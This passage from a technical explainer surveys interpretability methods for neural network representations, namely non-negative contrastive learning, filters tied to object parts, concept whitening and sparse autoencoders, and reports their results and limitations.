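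They prove that the best solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the units, if the images fall into hidden classes, the two copies behave like independent draws from the same class, and each class has at least one image that belongs to no other. In this solution, each unit represents one class, and its activation is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to that class.

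The classes depend on how the program alters the copies. If the copies of a coloured shape keep their colour and shape but vary in everything else, the classes are the four combinations of colour and shape, and the method will learn the combination code, with no unit for "red". If the program also recolours the copies at random, the classes are squares and circles. The designer therefore influences the concepts even without providing labels.

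Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their disentanglement score measures how much information a unit provides about the image that the other units do not.

| Measure | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement score, top unit (× 100) | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Disentanglement score, top 100 units (× 100) | 0.69 | 3.87 |
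| Disentanglement score, all units (× 100) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier on the final vector | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy after further training of the whole network | 77.3% | 79.2% |

Readability and accuracy both improved, but only the best units became more disentangled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the others are mostly noise. The disentanglement score also fits their theory badly. If every image belonged to just one class, one could always tell from the other units whether a given unit was on, so each unit in the ideal solution would score zero. Their sparsity results are easier to interpret. About 90 per cent of the entries in each image's vector were zero, compared with almost none in the ordinary network.

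### Tying filters to object parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a loss that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to a single part of one object category, without part labels. For an n × n activation map, they define n² + 1 templates. Each of the n² positive templates has its highest value at one position and becomes negative more than a quarter of the map's width away. The last template is negative everywhere. The method assigns each filter to the category that activates it most. An image from that category should produce a map that fits the positive template centred on the map's peak. Any other image should not activate the filter, so its map fits the negative template.

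The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the maps and the templates. Zhang and colleagues show that it has three terms:

loss = −H(template) + H(own category or not | map) + average of H(position | map).

The first term of the loss is constant. The second falls as the feature map better predicts whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and the third falls as the activation concentrates in one place. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) explains that the negative values around a template's peak penalise activation elsewhere.

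Zhang and colleagues assume that a concept belongs to one category and appears once in each object. The left and right eyes therefore need separate filters, and the loss would penalise a wheel filter that responded to both cars and buses. They leave textures and shared parts to future work.

To measure the effect, they found the part that each filter matched best. The filter's score is the share of images containing that part in which the filter's active region overlaps it with an IoU above 0.2. These are some of their results for six kinds of animal:

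| Network and task | Part score, ordinary | Part score, modified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one animal against the rest | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-16, one animal against the rest | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG-16, all six animals | 0.72 | 0.90 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M, all six animals | 0.50 | 0.73 | 81.9% | 88.0% |

The filters became much more consistent, at the cost of some accuracy when the network had to recognise only one animal. Accuracy improved when it had to tell six apart, perhaps because clear filters made the rest of the training easier. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which could account for some of the improvement. (Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding class selectivity reduced accuracy, but they rewarded it in every convolutional layer, not just near the top.)

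A filter scores well for matching any part, so a layer with only head detectors could have a very high average without covering the whole animal. Most of the filters that Zhang and colleagues inspected represented heads.

### Rotating chosen concepts onto the axes

Concept whitening uses labels to choose the axes directly. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of a network's batch normalisation layers with a module that works in two steps:

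1. Whitening subtracts the average activation vector and multiplies by a matrix, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. A rotation turns the axes so that example images of each chosen concept have the highest possible average activation on that concept's axis.

Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the module can use labelled examples to choose the rotation, a choice that unlabelled methods have no basis for making. The rotated code for coloured shapes is already white. Its average vector is (0.71, 0.71) for red images and (−0.71, 0.71) for squares. These vectors are at right angles, so the module can place an axis along each, and the new units are exactly c and s.

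The researchers added the concept whitening module to four networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed little, from a loss of 0.6 points in a ResNet-18 to gains of 0.2 in two other networks. They also measured the ratio of the similarity between activation vectors for different concepts to the similarity between vectors for the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 in one with concept whitening. It was 0.85 in a network trained to classify the concepts on dedicated units without whitening.

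Chen and colleagues measured the "purity" of an axis by how reliably images of its concept scored higher on it than other images. The axes were generally purer than both the best single filter in an ordinary network and concept vectors learned after training. But each network in these tests had only three or seven chosen concepts, so even a perfect result would leave most axes in a wide layer without an assigned meaning.

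### What a labelled unit can still carry

An axis that is pure by this measure can still carry a second concept, as the unit 2c + s did. Whitening would not allow that unit alongside a separate shape unit, because the two are correlated. But it would allow c + ½c·s, which equals 1.5 for red squares, 0.5 for red circles, −1.5 for blue squares and −0.5 for blue circles. This unit detects red perfectly and is uncorrelated with shape, but its magnitude is always 1.5 for squares and 0.5 for circles. Later layers could use that shape information, and someone who relied on the label "red" would miss it.

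A layer may not represent the concept that one of its axes is labelled with. Chen and colleagues assigned "airplane" to an axis in the second layer of a ResNet-18 and found that the images ranking highest on it showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on this axis than on the "bed" axis, which responded to warm colours. They consider this a useful way to discover what early layers represent, but it is useful only to someone who checks the images instead of relying on the label.

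Whitening also can't give each of two correlated concepts an accurate axis. In the earlier example, colour matches shape 90 per cent of the time, so the two have a correlation of 0.8, but the module's axes must be uncorrelated. The best compromise gives each axis a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other. Chen and colleagues mention aeroplanes and sky as a likely case, and suggest grouping related concepts into subspaces, with correlations allowed inside each group. A reader would then have to interpret the units in a group together.

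Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require choosing concepts in advance. Cui and colleagues prove that when features are so sparse that an SAE can recover them exactly, the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries. As with non-negative contrastive learning, an assumption about the data rules out rotated solutions. But the proof requires the dictionary to have exactly as many entries as there are features, and nobody knows that number for a real network.

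For features that overlap more often, one proposal is to change how the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct every unit's activation equally well, even though the units that mix the most features are the least reliable guide to any of them. The modified training gives those units less weight in the reconstruction error, and the resulting features were reportedly more often limited to a single concept.
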